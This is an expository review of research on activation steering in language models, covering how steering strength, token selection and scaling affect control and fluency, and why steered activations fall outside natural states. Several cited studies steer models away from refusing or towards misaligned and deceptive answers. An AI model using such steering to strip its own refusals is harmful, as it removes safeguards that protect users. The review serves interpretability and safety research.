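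β = λ × (combined attention weight of all the steered tokens) / (attention weight of the single token)

If five tokens receive equal attention, steering only one of them requires five times the strength λ used when steering all of them. If two tokens have attention weights of 1/4 and 3/4, steering only the first requires 4λ, while steering only the second requires 4λ/3. The best single token to steer is therefore one that later tokens attend to strongly.

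The rule assumes that the text, the other tokens' vectors and the attention weights all stay fixed. Real steering breaks this assumption because it changes the keys, which alters the weights, and it changes what the model writes next. Zhu and Zhu's limit on the error from changing weights includes the squares of both strengths, so the approximation becomes less reliable when one very strong push replaces many weak ones.

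They tested the rule on 100 harmful requests in OLMo 3 7B, comparing steering at 128 positions with a strength of 0.1 to steering at one position with various strengths. The strength that the rule predicted for one position came closest to the attention output of the 128-position steering. This does not show that it is the best strength for control, because a perfect match would also reproduce the damage that steering all 128 positions causes.

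The rule explains only part of Gao and colleagues' table. If attention is equal across tokens, a prompt of 10 to 16 tokens would explain why the last token could take 10 to 16 times as much steering as the whole prompt. But the same reasoning predicts that steering 32 generated tokens would cause a breakdown at a much lower strength than steering one prompt token, and it did not.

Zhu and Zhu also showed how steering one token can have the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. Suppose the last prompt token has an attention weight of 3 and a value of 2, and an added word would have a weight of 1 and a value of 10. Together they would have a weight of 4 and an average value of (3 × 2 + 1 × 10)/4 = 4. Steering can produce the same output by raising the existing token's weight from 3 to 4 and its value from 2 to 4.

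For a single attention head with a fixed context, a suitable vector provably exists whenever some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value. In OLMo 3 7B, steering tended to match the effect of a prompt less closely with more prompt words or more steered tokens, so steering every token does not make the match closer.

### Stopping abruptly or fading out

Prefix steering stops abruptly. Zhu and Zhu compared it on OLMo 3 7B with two schedules that fade out instead, where t counts tokens from the last prompt token and c₀ is the starting strength:

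linear decay: strength = c₀ × (1 − t/K), and zero after token K

exponential decay: strength = c₀ × exp(−t/128)

The alternatives also included two controllers that adjust steering strength according to the model's state ("Does gradual blending work better than an abrupt change?"). These alternatives gave stronger control than a short prefix in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

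This is not a clean test of whether a gradual ending helps, because the two schedules apply very different total amounts of steering. With exponential decay, the strength is still 96 per cent of its starting value at token 5 and 37 per cent at token 128. Over a 512-token answer, the strengths add up to about 126 times c₀, compared with 5 times c₀ for the five-token prefix. The test does show that an abrupt stop is not obviously harmful. A cleaner test would compare the five-token prefix with a schedule that has the same total but fades out over perhaps ten tokens.

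### What carries the effect forward?

When steering at the last prompt token affects an answer line written hundreds of tokens later, the effect must travel through either the altered token itself or the first words of the answer, which steering may have changed.

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, called the *KV cache*, instead of recomputing them at every step. If we steer a prompt token, its altered keys and values stay in the cache until the answer is finished, so later tokens can keep attending to them.

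*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) lets the model process the prompt normally, then edits the stored keys and values of one token at every layer, once. The model never passes these stored keys and values through its layers again, so an edit at one layer does not add to the edit at the next the way it can with ordinary steering.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains steering vectors for a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt and does not steer the generated tokens. It attributes the effect mainly to changes in the cache. It reports that these vectors damage capability less than trained vectors that act on the full sequence, and add 37 times less computation. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found that moving the cache between a fine-tuned model and another version of it can transfer or remove the fine-tuned model's conventions and dispositions.

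These results show that stored states can start a behaviour, but not that they sustain it. In each case, the edited cache also changes the first words of the answer, which then become part of the context.

A refusal could easily persist through the text alone, since a chatbot that has written "Sorry, I cannot help" will usually go on refusing. The formatting results are harder to explain this way, because the opening lines of a solution rarely show how the final answer will look. The altered cache seems more likely to have preserved the formatting effect, although steering might also have changed the style of the intermediate steps, making one format more natural.

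Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the behaviour continues because of the text already written or because of the altered keys and values in the cache. Two experiments could separate these explanations. After steering one prompt token and letting the model write 20 more, a researcher could discard the cache and recompute it from the same text without steering. If the behaviour continues, the text is enough to sustain it. The researcher could also keep the prompt token's altered keys and values but replace the 20 written tokens with ones from an unsteered run. If the behaviour returns, the stored states are enough to produce it.

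### Steering tokens at random

Another way to reduce the dose is to steer throughout the answer but skip many tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with probability p, regardless of what the token was. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, aiming to reduce toxic language or to add fear or sadness to neutral text. Each steered token received the same strength as in full steering, so p = 0.5 meant about half the dose.

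In Llama, random steering with p = 0.5 achieved over 95 per cent of the toxicity reduction from full steering. Steering for emotions needed a higher p, reaching over 75 per cent of the full effect by p = 0.7. In the Gemma toxicity test, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with p, so skipping tokens preserved some fluency.

Eshraghi and colleagues searched for the best strength at each value of p and found that it tended to rise as p fell. This agrees with the direction of Zhu and Zhu's rule, since steering fewer tokens requires more strength to have the same effect.

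In all of these tests, the program rescaled the token's vector to its original length after each push, limited how far it could extend along the steering direction, and penalised repeated words. In one test on Gemma, these safeguards reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30, so random steering could do much more damage without them.

### Steering the tokens that need it

Random selection wastes steering on tokens that already show the desired behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that a written prompt also acts unevenly, strongly changing the activations of some generated tokens and barely affecting others. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues therefore tested two gates, which are rules that choose tokens to steer by how well each token matches the target.

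The threshold gate works as follows:

1. Before steering a token, the program measures how far its vector extends along the desired direction. This number is the token's alignment.
2. If the alignment is below a fixed threshold, the program adds the steering vector at full strength. Otherwise it leaves the token alone.

The researchers set the threshold in advance, using separate examples, so that the gate steers a chosen share of tokens, called the budget. They kept steering on during calibration because steering one token affects the alignment of later tokens.

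This gate looks at one token at a time, so it treats a brief dip in the same way as a long drift away from the target. The feedback gate adds a short memory:

1. It converts the alignment to standard deviations above or below the typical level.
2. It subtracts the result from a target level of 0.75 to get the error, e.
3. It updates a running average of the errors: new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × e.
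4. It calculates the probability of steering: p = b + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × average. Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.
5. It makes a random draw with that probability and, if the draw succeeds, steers the token at full strength.

The constant b sets the budget. Suppose b is −0.4 and the text drifts off target for three tokens before recovering:

| Token | Alignment | Error | Running average | Probability of steering |
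|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |

If the drift continued, the probability would level off at 0.80. Most of the response comes from the current token and a little from the memory.

A feedback rule can overcorrect if each push is too strong. Eshraghi and colleagues analysed this in a simplified model where a share φ of each token's alignment carries over to the next, and steering raises the next token's alignment by g. With the settings above, the gate is stable if g is no larger than φ. For example, if 60 per cent of the alignment carries over, each push should add no more than 0.6 standard deviations. Even a stable gate usually settles somewhat off its target, because the running average gives old errors less and less weight.

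### Results at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues compared their gates with random selection and several other gates, including some that steer where the model is uncertain about the next token. Every gate used the same vector, layer and strength, and on the test prompts the share of tokens it steered stayed within 4 percentage points of the budget. Any difference in the results should therefore come from the choice of tokens, which makes the comparison a practical test of uneven allocation. The theory of schedules also favours uneven allocation ("How should a limited amount of steering be spread over the steps?").

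The threshold and feedback gates changed behaviour the most in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the random and uncertainty gates. The differences shrank at larger budgets, where every gate steered mostly the same tokens. The feedback gate achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the full effect for fear and sadness by steering about half the tokens.

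The next table shows the damage, measured by the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B's answers to ordinary instructions, with a budget of 50 per cent for the three gates.

| Method | Steering away from toxicity | Steering towards fear |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Feedback gate | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Threshold gate | 24.5 | 27.1 |
| Random gate | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Full steering | 41.2 | 48.6 |

The toxicity column may make the two alignment-based gates look better than they are. Answers to ordinary instructions are rarely toxic, so these gates may have had few tokens to correct and steered less than half of the text, whereas the random gate always steers half. The check on actual budgets covered the toxicity and emotion prompts but not these instructions. Fear is a fairer test because ordinary answers are not fearful, which leaves plenty to correct. On fear, the feedback gate still did much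 less damage than the random gate, so its choice of tokens does seem to matter.

A steered answer can be fluent but less useful, for example because it keeps mentioning fear. Two judge models rated the feedback gate's answers above unsteered ones in about 56 per cent of comparisons for toxicity, but in only 45 and 46 per cent for fear.

The feedback gate's memory, a running average, brought only a small improvement. In a separate test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, a gate with a constant probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. A gate that responded only to the current token lowered it by 0.21, and adding the running average lowered it by 0.24. The last two results each varied by about 0.02 between runs. The simpler threshold gate is probably good enough for most purposes, except when the budget is very small.

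### When is a brief start enough?

Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that steering can often stop after a few tokens, while the feedback gate works by turning steering back on whenever the text drifts. These findings are compatible if some behaviours sustain themselves once started and others fade. A polite refusal tends to lead to more refusal. A frightened opening sentence has less influence on what follows, and a story can soon move on to something else.

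Data in *A Coin Flip Per Token* fit this explanation. Besides steering random tokens, Eshraghi and colleagues steered the first 32 or 64 tokens in a random share p of the texts and left the other texts alone. At the same p, steering random tokens usually had the larger effect, but it also steered more tokens. With p = 0.9, random selection steered 87 per cent of all tokens, while the 32-token block covered 27 per cent.

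Block steering leaves some texts unsteered, so dividing its average effect by p estimates its effect on the steered texts. The ranges below cover five values of p in Gemma 2 2B.

| Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|
| First 32 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.08–0.12 |
| First 64 | 0.22–0.26 | 0.10–0.18 |
| Random 87 per cent | 0.26 | 0.25 |

For toxicity, steering the first 32 tokens achieved most of the effect of steering nearly all tokens, and steering 64 added little. For fear, steering the first 32 achieved less than half of the effect, and steering 64 still fell well short. Steering a short prefix could therefore be a starting point for preventing toxic language, but a lasting emotional tone will probably need more steering later.

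The type of model may also matter. Both of Eshraghi and colleagues' studies used base models, which continue a text and have not learned to behave as assistants. A chatbot has seen many complete refusals in training, so a small push may be enough to start one, whereas a base model continuing half a sentence from an internet forum has no such routine.

An obvious design would steer the last prompt token and then use a feedback gate to correct any drift. Neither group tested this combination or compared prefix steering directly with the feedback gate.

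The evidence also comes from small models and mostly short texts. Eshraghi and colleagues used models with 2 and 8 billion parameters and measured behaviour over at most 128 tokens. Zhu and Zhu's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they limited answers on safety and tone to 512 tokens. Only the maths solutions could run to thousands of tokens, but the model had to show the desired behaviour just once, in the last line. Keeping up a tone or a refusal through a long conversation is harder, and steering only briefly at the start may not be enough.

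## How does the effect change as steering gets stronger?

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and steering adds its strength a directly to the log-odds of the one we want (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's). Without steering, the log-odds are −2, so:

probability of the wanted token = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − a))

Let the damage to the text be a²/2, the same quadratic cost as in the theory of schedules.

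| Strength | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 88% | 8 |
| 6 | 98% | 18 |

Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 2 raises the probability by 38 percentage points and the penalty by 2. Going from 2 to 4 raises the probability by another 38 points, but the penalty grows by 6. Going from 4 to 6 adds 10 to the penalty and only 10 points to the probability, which is already close to its maximum.

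### What theory predicts

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives such curves for a simplified language model. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate groups of words, called concepts. Each context contains words from only one concept, and a word is more likely after a context from its own concept. The model stores one vector per context and converts it directly into word probabilities, with no layers in between. It matches the training data perfectly. The steering vector is the mean vector for contexts that show the target concept minus the mean vector for contexts that do not.

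Under these assumptions, steering with strength α changes the probability of each token z as follows:

steered probability of z ∝ p(z) × exp(α · M(z))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability, and M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the target contexts minus its average in the others. Suppose we steer towards joy, and the next word is "ecstatic" (M = 3), "happy" (M = 2) or "cold" (M = 0). The last column gives the increase in *cross-entropy*, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text. (Perplexity is its exponential.)

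| Strength | "Ecstatic" | "Happy" | Either joyful word | "Cold" | Extra cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 53% | 68% | 32% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 53% | 96% | 4% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 99.98% | 0.02% | 6.6 |

A word gains probability as long as its M is above the average for the words the model currently favours. Steering raises that average, so "happy" gains probability at first and then loses it to "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall like this, and that tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it. The probability of the whole concept only rises, along an S-shaped curve. In this example, increasing the strength past 2 hardly makes the text more joyful and mainly narrows the range of joyful words.

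For weak steering, they also derived the cost:

extra cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

The variance is taken over the tokens the model would normally produce, then averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error, and the error curve is flat at its minimum. The approximation soon becomes inaccurate as α grows. In the example, the variance is 0.72, so the formula gives 0.36 at α = 1, but the true value is 0.51.

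### Why extreme steering erases the prompt

Real transformers also contain *layer normalisation*, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it and again before the model computes token probabilities. Only the residual stream's direction then matters, and a large enough steering vector almost entirely determines that direction.

For example, two prompts with the vectors (2, 1) and (1, −2) start at right angles. Steering both along v = (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5 moves them to (5, 5) and (4, 2), which are 18 degrees apart. A strength of 100 moves them to (62, 81) and (61, 78), which are less than one degree apart, so after rescaling the model can barely distinguish the two prompts.

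Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when every token is steered, the output probabilities approach fixed values as steering gets stronger. These values depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off at extreme strengths.

### How well real models fit

The experiments tested the predictions by steering eleven models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, towards 12 concepts such as "joy", "evil" and "medical". The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words for "evil" included "murderous" and "deadly". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at the extremes.

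The S-shaped curve for whole concepts fitted less well. A judge model labelled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and most of the curves had the expected shape. But for some layers and concepts, a punctuation mark became the most likely next token over a range of strengths, and the text broke down without showing the concept. The words that dominated under strong steering generally weren't the ones with the highest M, except when the researchers steered the final layer. The theory explains the shape of the curves but doesn't give the right strength for a particular model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that has the largest effect while keeping damage within a set limit.

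Studies that score whole answers often find that the steered behaviour peaks and then declines. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers. Expression of the trait usually peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, while coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient rose. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, continued to benefit from stronger steering. The decline is compatible with the theory because concept probability is defined over single words, and a string of joyful words can have a high concept probability without being a joyful answer.

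The usable range can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once to see whether it would give harmful answers. At a strength of 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one counted as misaligned. Only 63 responses were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5. A low misalignment score can therefore mean either that steering barely changed the responses or that it made nearly all of them incoherent.

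Stronger steering can also make replies worse in ways less obvious than nonsense. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes changing one neuron to make a chatbot colder. The replies generally became more distant as the strength rose to 0.4, but at 0.5 they became vaguer instead of colder.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared three steering methods with a written prompt and with light fine-tuning. The steering methods were Contrastive Activation Addition; ITI, which derives its directions from a classifier; and Linear AcT, which learns a formula that maps ordinary activations to ones typical of the target. The tests used three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3-3B, each in a base version and an *instruction-tuned* version,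 which is further trained to follow requests.

In one task, the models had to include a concept such as "carrot" in their answers to requests like "Tell a story". Each model gave 1,000 answers for each of the 60 concepts with each method. In the other task, the models had to avoid toxic language after prompts designed to provoke it. A larger model scored the results from 0 to 2.

In base models, steering that succeeded in adding a concept also made the text much less fluent and less faithful to the request. One steered answer repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Contrastive Activation Addition had the best balance of the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning added concepts more reliably and with better fluency. All three steering methods beat prompting and fine-tuning at removing toxicity, but this was the only removal task, so the advantage may not extend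 to removing other things.

Steering towards a concept barely raised the instruction-tuned models' scores, and their answers remained fluent and on topic. Steering still reduced toxicity somewhat. Instruction tuning doesn't make steering impossible, since Herbster and colleagues changed the honesty and compassion of chat models substantially after searching for a good layer and strength. Training an assistant to answer the question may make it harder to steer towards an unrelated concept, such as carrots, than towards a different attitude.

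Bas and Novak's comparison with prompting suggests that the kind of behaviour matters. These are their average trait scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

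They argue that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but cannot easily supply the facts and vocabulary needed to imitate a particular person. Even where steering and prompting had similar trait scores, steering produced less coherent text. Across all behaviours, average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested a larger set of steering methods for adding concepts, and a written prompt still produced the largest overall improvement in two Gemma 2 chat models, at 0.79 and 1.06. The best method that did not use a prompt reached 0.63 and 0.91, and some steering methods produced almost no improvement.

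Macocco and colleagues also found that perplexity did not correlate with the judge's fluency scores. As with LLaDA, repetitive text had low perplexity, while unusual but well-written sentences could have high perplexity. The number of different words divided by the total number of words matched the fluency scores much better, with a correlation of 0.81. Choosing a steering strength by perplexity alone could therefore select a setting at which the model repeats itself.

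### Text and images

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured strength-response curves for text and images in the same three models. UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid each use the same weights to generate both, one token at a time. They steered eight concepts, such as happy/sad and clean/dirty. For each model and type of output, they chose a separate range of strengths that extended just past the point where outputs broke down.

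For text, the effect peaked at 40 per cent of the range of steering strengths, where fluency was about three quarters of normal. Beyond that, fluency collapsed and the effect weakened. The effect probably did weaken, because Zeng and colleagues told the judge that broken or repetitive text could still show the concept. Images declined gently, with over 90 per cent of the maximum effect and about 90 per cent of normal coherence at 60 per cent of the range.

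In absolute terms, however, images do not tolerate stronger steering than text does. With steering vectors of length 1, the tested strengths went up to 100 for text and only 10 for images in UniAR, 25 and 1.5 in Emu3.5, and 25 and 0.5 in Liquid.

Part of the gap comes from the size of the activations. In Emu3.5, text activations are about 19 times as large as image activations, which is enough to explain the 17-fold difference in range. In Liquid they are only 3 times as large, and in UniAR the two are nearly equal in size, so something else must account for most of the difference in those two models. One candidate is the number of steered tokens, since each image had 256 or 1,024 tokens and each text had at most 96.

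### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these curves are averages, so they can rise smoothly while steering makes the results worse on many individual inputs. If steering raises the log-odds of the wanted answer by 3 on two questions and lowers them by 1 on a third, the average is still an increase of about 1.7.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, so steering towards short-sightedness should favour the 10 dollars. On about a third of the questions, steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the other one. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across the sets. Braun counted every negative change, however small,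 so many of these shifts may not have changed the model's choice.

Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours would respond reliably:

- **Agreement in direction.** Each pair of examples gives its own difference vector, and the steering vector is their average, which gets shorter the more their directions disagree. In the most steerable sets, individual differences were about twice as long as their average. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long.
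- **Separation.** Braun divided the distance between the two groups' averages by their spread along the steering direction. If the averages are 5 apart and both groups have a bell-shaped spread of 1, a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies under 1 per cent of examples. With a spread of 5, it misclassifies 31 per cent.

The spread of examples within each group seems to be essential to steering success. Bas and Novak found no correlation between steering success and the size of the difference between positive and negative examples (r = −0.05). Two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap heavily if the examples within them vary widely.

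Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and some pairs of vectors for the same behaviour were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07. None of the seven kinds was clearly better, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single fixed direction is too simple for some behaviours. Braun tested one older model and measured its preference between two answers, so failures could be more or less common in longer text or newer models.

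In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, steering raises the target concept's probability in every context, so it cannot have the opposite effect on any input. But a concept in that model is a fixed set of words, whereas in Braun's questions the wanted answer may be "A" in one case and "B" in the next.

When steering fails on a prompt, increasing the strength is a poor remedy. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 shifted the answers to nearly all of these prompts, but many of the answers were incoherent or off topic. Choosing the layer separately for each question may be more useful, since it made steering work in the intended direction more often in Gadgil and colleagues' tests.

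It may also help to check the prompt before steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* classified the failures in which steering did not produce the target word. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of cases depending on the concepts, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept for that prompt, which left little for steering to amplify.

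### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength using single questions in a chat, but many models now work as agents that call tools over several turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the full strength-response curve in both settings and found the strength that produced half of the maximum effect for each model. "Bypass" means steering the model away from refusing, and "induce" means steering to produce the behaviour.

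| Model and test | Half-effect strength in chat | As an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% |

In four of the six tests, the agent needed clearly less steering than the chatbot, so a strength that is moderate in chat could be excessive in an agent. The change for Qwen2.5-3B was within the margin of error. The increase for Llama is also uncertain, because its margin of error includes zero under a stricter rule for which strengths to count. Pinto excluded two other tests because their results were unreliable at the relevant strengths. In one, the agent's output had broken down before the supposed half-effect point.

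Comparing the agent and the chatbot at a single strength would have been misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B's "induce" test, steering had 10 times as much effect on the agent as on the chatbot at one strength and 0.84 times as much at another. The effect reaches a similar maximum in both, so they differ most at strengths where it has started to rise in one but not the other. In all five tests where Pinto examined this ratio, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

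Activation size does not explain the shift. Activations were 9 to 14 per cent smaller in the agent setting for every model checked, so the same steering strength should have had a larger effect in all of them, including Llama. Pinto recommends repeating the sweep in the setting where the steering will run.

### Units of strength

Gemma's half-effect strength of 2,320 does not mean that it needs hundreds of times as much steering as Llama, because a coefficient has no meaning without a scale. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a *relative strength* alongside each coefficient:

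relative strength = |coefficient| × length of the steering vector / typical length of the activations at that layer

Suppose one study multiplies a vector of length 50 by 4, in a layer where activations have a typical length of 300. Another multiplies a vector of length 1 by 100, where the typical length is 400. The relative strengths are 0.67 and 0.25, so the first study steers more strongly at each token, despite its smaller coefficient. But if the first study steers one token and the second steers 200, the second has a much larger total dose, 50 compared with 0.67.

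The same steering coefficient can produce very different changes depending on its scale. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the activations had lengths of about 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral examples had lengths of 33 to 59. Setting a coefficient of 1 equal to one full activation length would have moved the activations about seven times as far as the natural difference between the examples. The researchers rejected that scale because they expected it to produce broken text (see "Why do large or abrupt changes push a model into states it never normally enters?").

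Typical activation length also varies between models and layers. It grows with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), and many papers still report raw coefficients. Even within one layer, the average length can be a poor summary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that lengths varied much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma models than in Llama and Qwen models. Scaling the push to each token's own activation avoids this problem, but some methods have no coefficient to scale. A method that rotates the activation has an angle instead, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* points out.

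Steering at the same relative strength can have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes steering a 2-billion-parameter model with a push scaled to activation length. That length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficient gave a push 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and coherence collapsed there. The paper attributes the collapse to the larger push. But relative to activation length, the push was the same at both layers, so the cause may have been layer 24's position near the end of the model.

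Dividing steering strength by the typical activation length doesn't make models fully comparable either. Across the six tests in the table above, the half-effect strengths in chat differ by a factor of 479. When Pinto scaled them this way, the factor fell to 22, or to only 2.7 without Gemma. The scaled strengths can suggest a starting point for a sweep on a new model, but that starting point could be far off, as it would be for Gemma.

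## Why do large or abrupt changes push a model into states it never normally enters?

Training adjusts a network's weights until the network gives good outputs from the hidden states its training data produce. The network also computes outputs from other hidden states, but training has not corrected those outputs.

A hidden state can be abnormal in its length or direction. It can also combine features that never occur together, even though each has an ordinary value. This kind of abnormality is the hardest to notice.

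Suppose a state has two features, x and y, and its only natural values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A unit in a later layer computes:

max(0, x + y − 1.5)

In both natural states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), x + y = 1, which is below the unit's threshold of 1.5, so the unit outputs 0. Copying x = 1 from the first state into the second gives (1, 1), and the unit outputs 0.5. Each coordinate still has a normal value, but later layers now receive a signal from the unit that they never received in training. Copying x only halfway gives (0.5, 1), which just reaches the threshold, so the unit still outputs 0. A large change can therefore have effects that a smaller change in the same direction does not.

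Blending the two whole states keeps the unit silent but doesn't guarantee a normal state. At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), x + y is still 1, so the unit outputs 0. Any unit of this form that reads the state directly and is silent at both natural states is also silent everywhere on the line between them. But the model has never produced (0.5, 0.5), and units further on may respond to it. Suppose the next layer computes a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, y − 0.5), and a unit after that computes max(0, 0.25 − a − b). In both natural states a + b = 0.5, so this unit is silent. At the midpoint a and b are both 0, so it outputs 0.25.

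### How far steered states lie from natural ones

Almost any steering vector puts a language model into a state that no prompt would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this for random vectors and for differences of means. The number of possible prompts is finite, so natural states are separate points in a continuous space, and a shifted state lands on one of them with probability zero. Even if a vector is designed to match another prompt's state exactly at one token, the states differ again at the next. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. The result holds even at a steering strength of 0.0001, so it cannot explain why strong steering damages text and weak steering often does not.

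Mishra and colleagues measured the size of the gap in three small models by trying every token in the vocabulary to see which came closest to reproducing a given activation. One token matched each unsteered activation almost perfectly, but none came close to matching the steered ones. Even with strong steering, the nearest token was usually still the original one, which suggests that steering moved the state away from its starting point without bringing it near any other prompt's state.

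Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, compared whole collections of states. They were interested in interventions that researchers use to find out what a hidden state represents, and they measured three of them on Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- adding a difference of means, as in ordinary steering
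- replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of a state carries a particular variable and copies that part from one input to another

The main measure was the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one collection must move to match another. For all three methods, altered states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. This was true even of the autoencoder, which is meant to reproduce the original state.

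They also proved that copying coordinates between states will eventually produce an unnatural state for almost any arrangement of natural states. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, copying x from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes is safe, because it is the only one in which every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

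Adding a vector has a similar problem when natural states lie along a curve. If the states for the seven days of the week form a ring, a straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside, where there are no natural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along the curve. Following the curve kept the outputs close to the model's normal ones, while straight lines passed through regions far from them. A search in the other direction, for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, gave a path that followed the curve more closely than a straight line did.

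### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a shift away from the natural states *divergence* and argue that it is often harmless. If later layers use only x + y, then adding (5, −5) moves the state a long way without changing any output. This doesn't matter to someone studying what the output depends on, but it could mislead someone studying how x alone contributes. Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

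Harmful divergence activates what they call a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive in natural states but affects the output after an intervention. Their example is a small network with three units, which assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than 0. There are two natural states for class A and two for class B. Adding the difference between the class averages to the B states turns both into A:

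| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, first | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, second | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention produced the intended answers in both cases, but in the first it did so through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state.

Grant and colleagues then moved the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. Unit 3 became inactive and the network no longer output A, which they take as confirmation that the original success came from divergence. This check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest point is the exact midpoint of the two A states, and the network gives that midpoint a total of 0, so it does not classify a blend of two natural A states as A. The same projection also cancels the second success, which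 used a normal unit.

A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can switch the answer to a third class, C. Natural states switch only when the signal exceeds 1.25, but the first altered state switches at 0.75. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would conclude that the intervention had no side effects. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant* change. Finding them all would require testing every possible context.

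### Training an intervention to stay close

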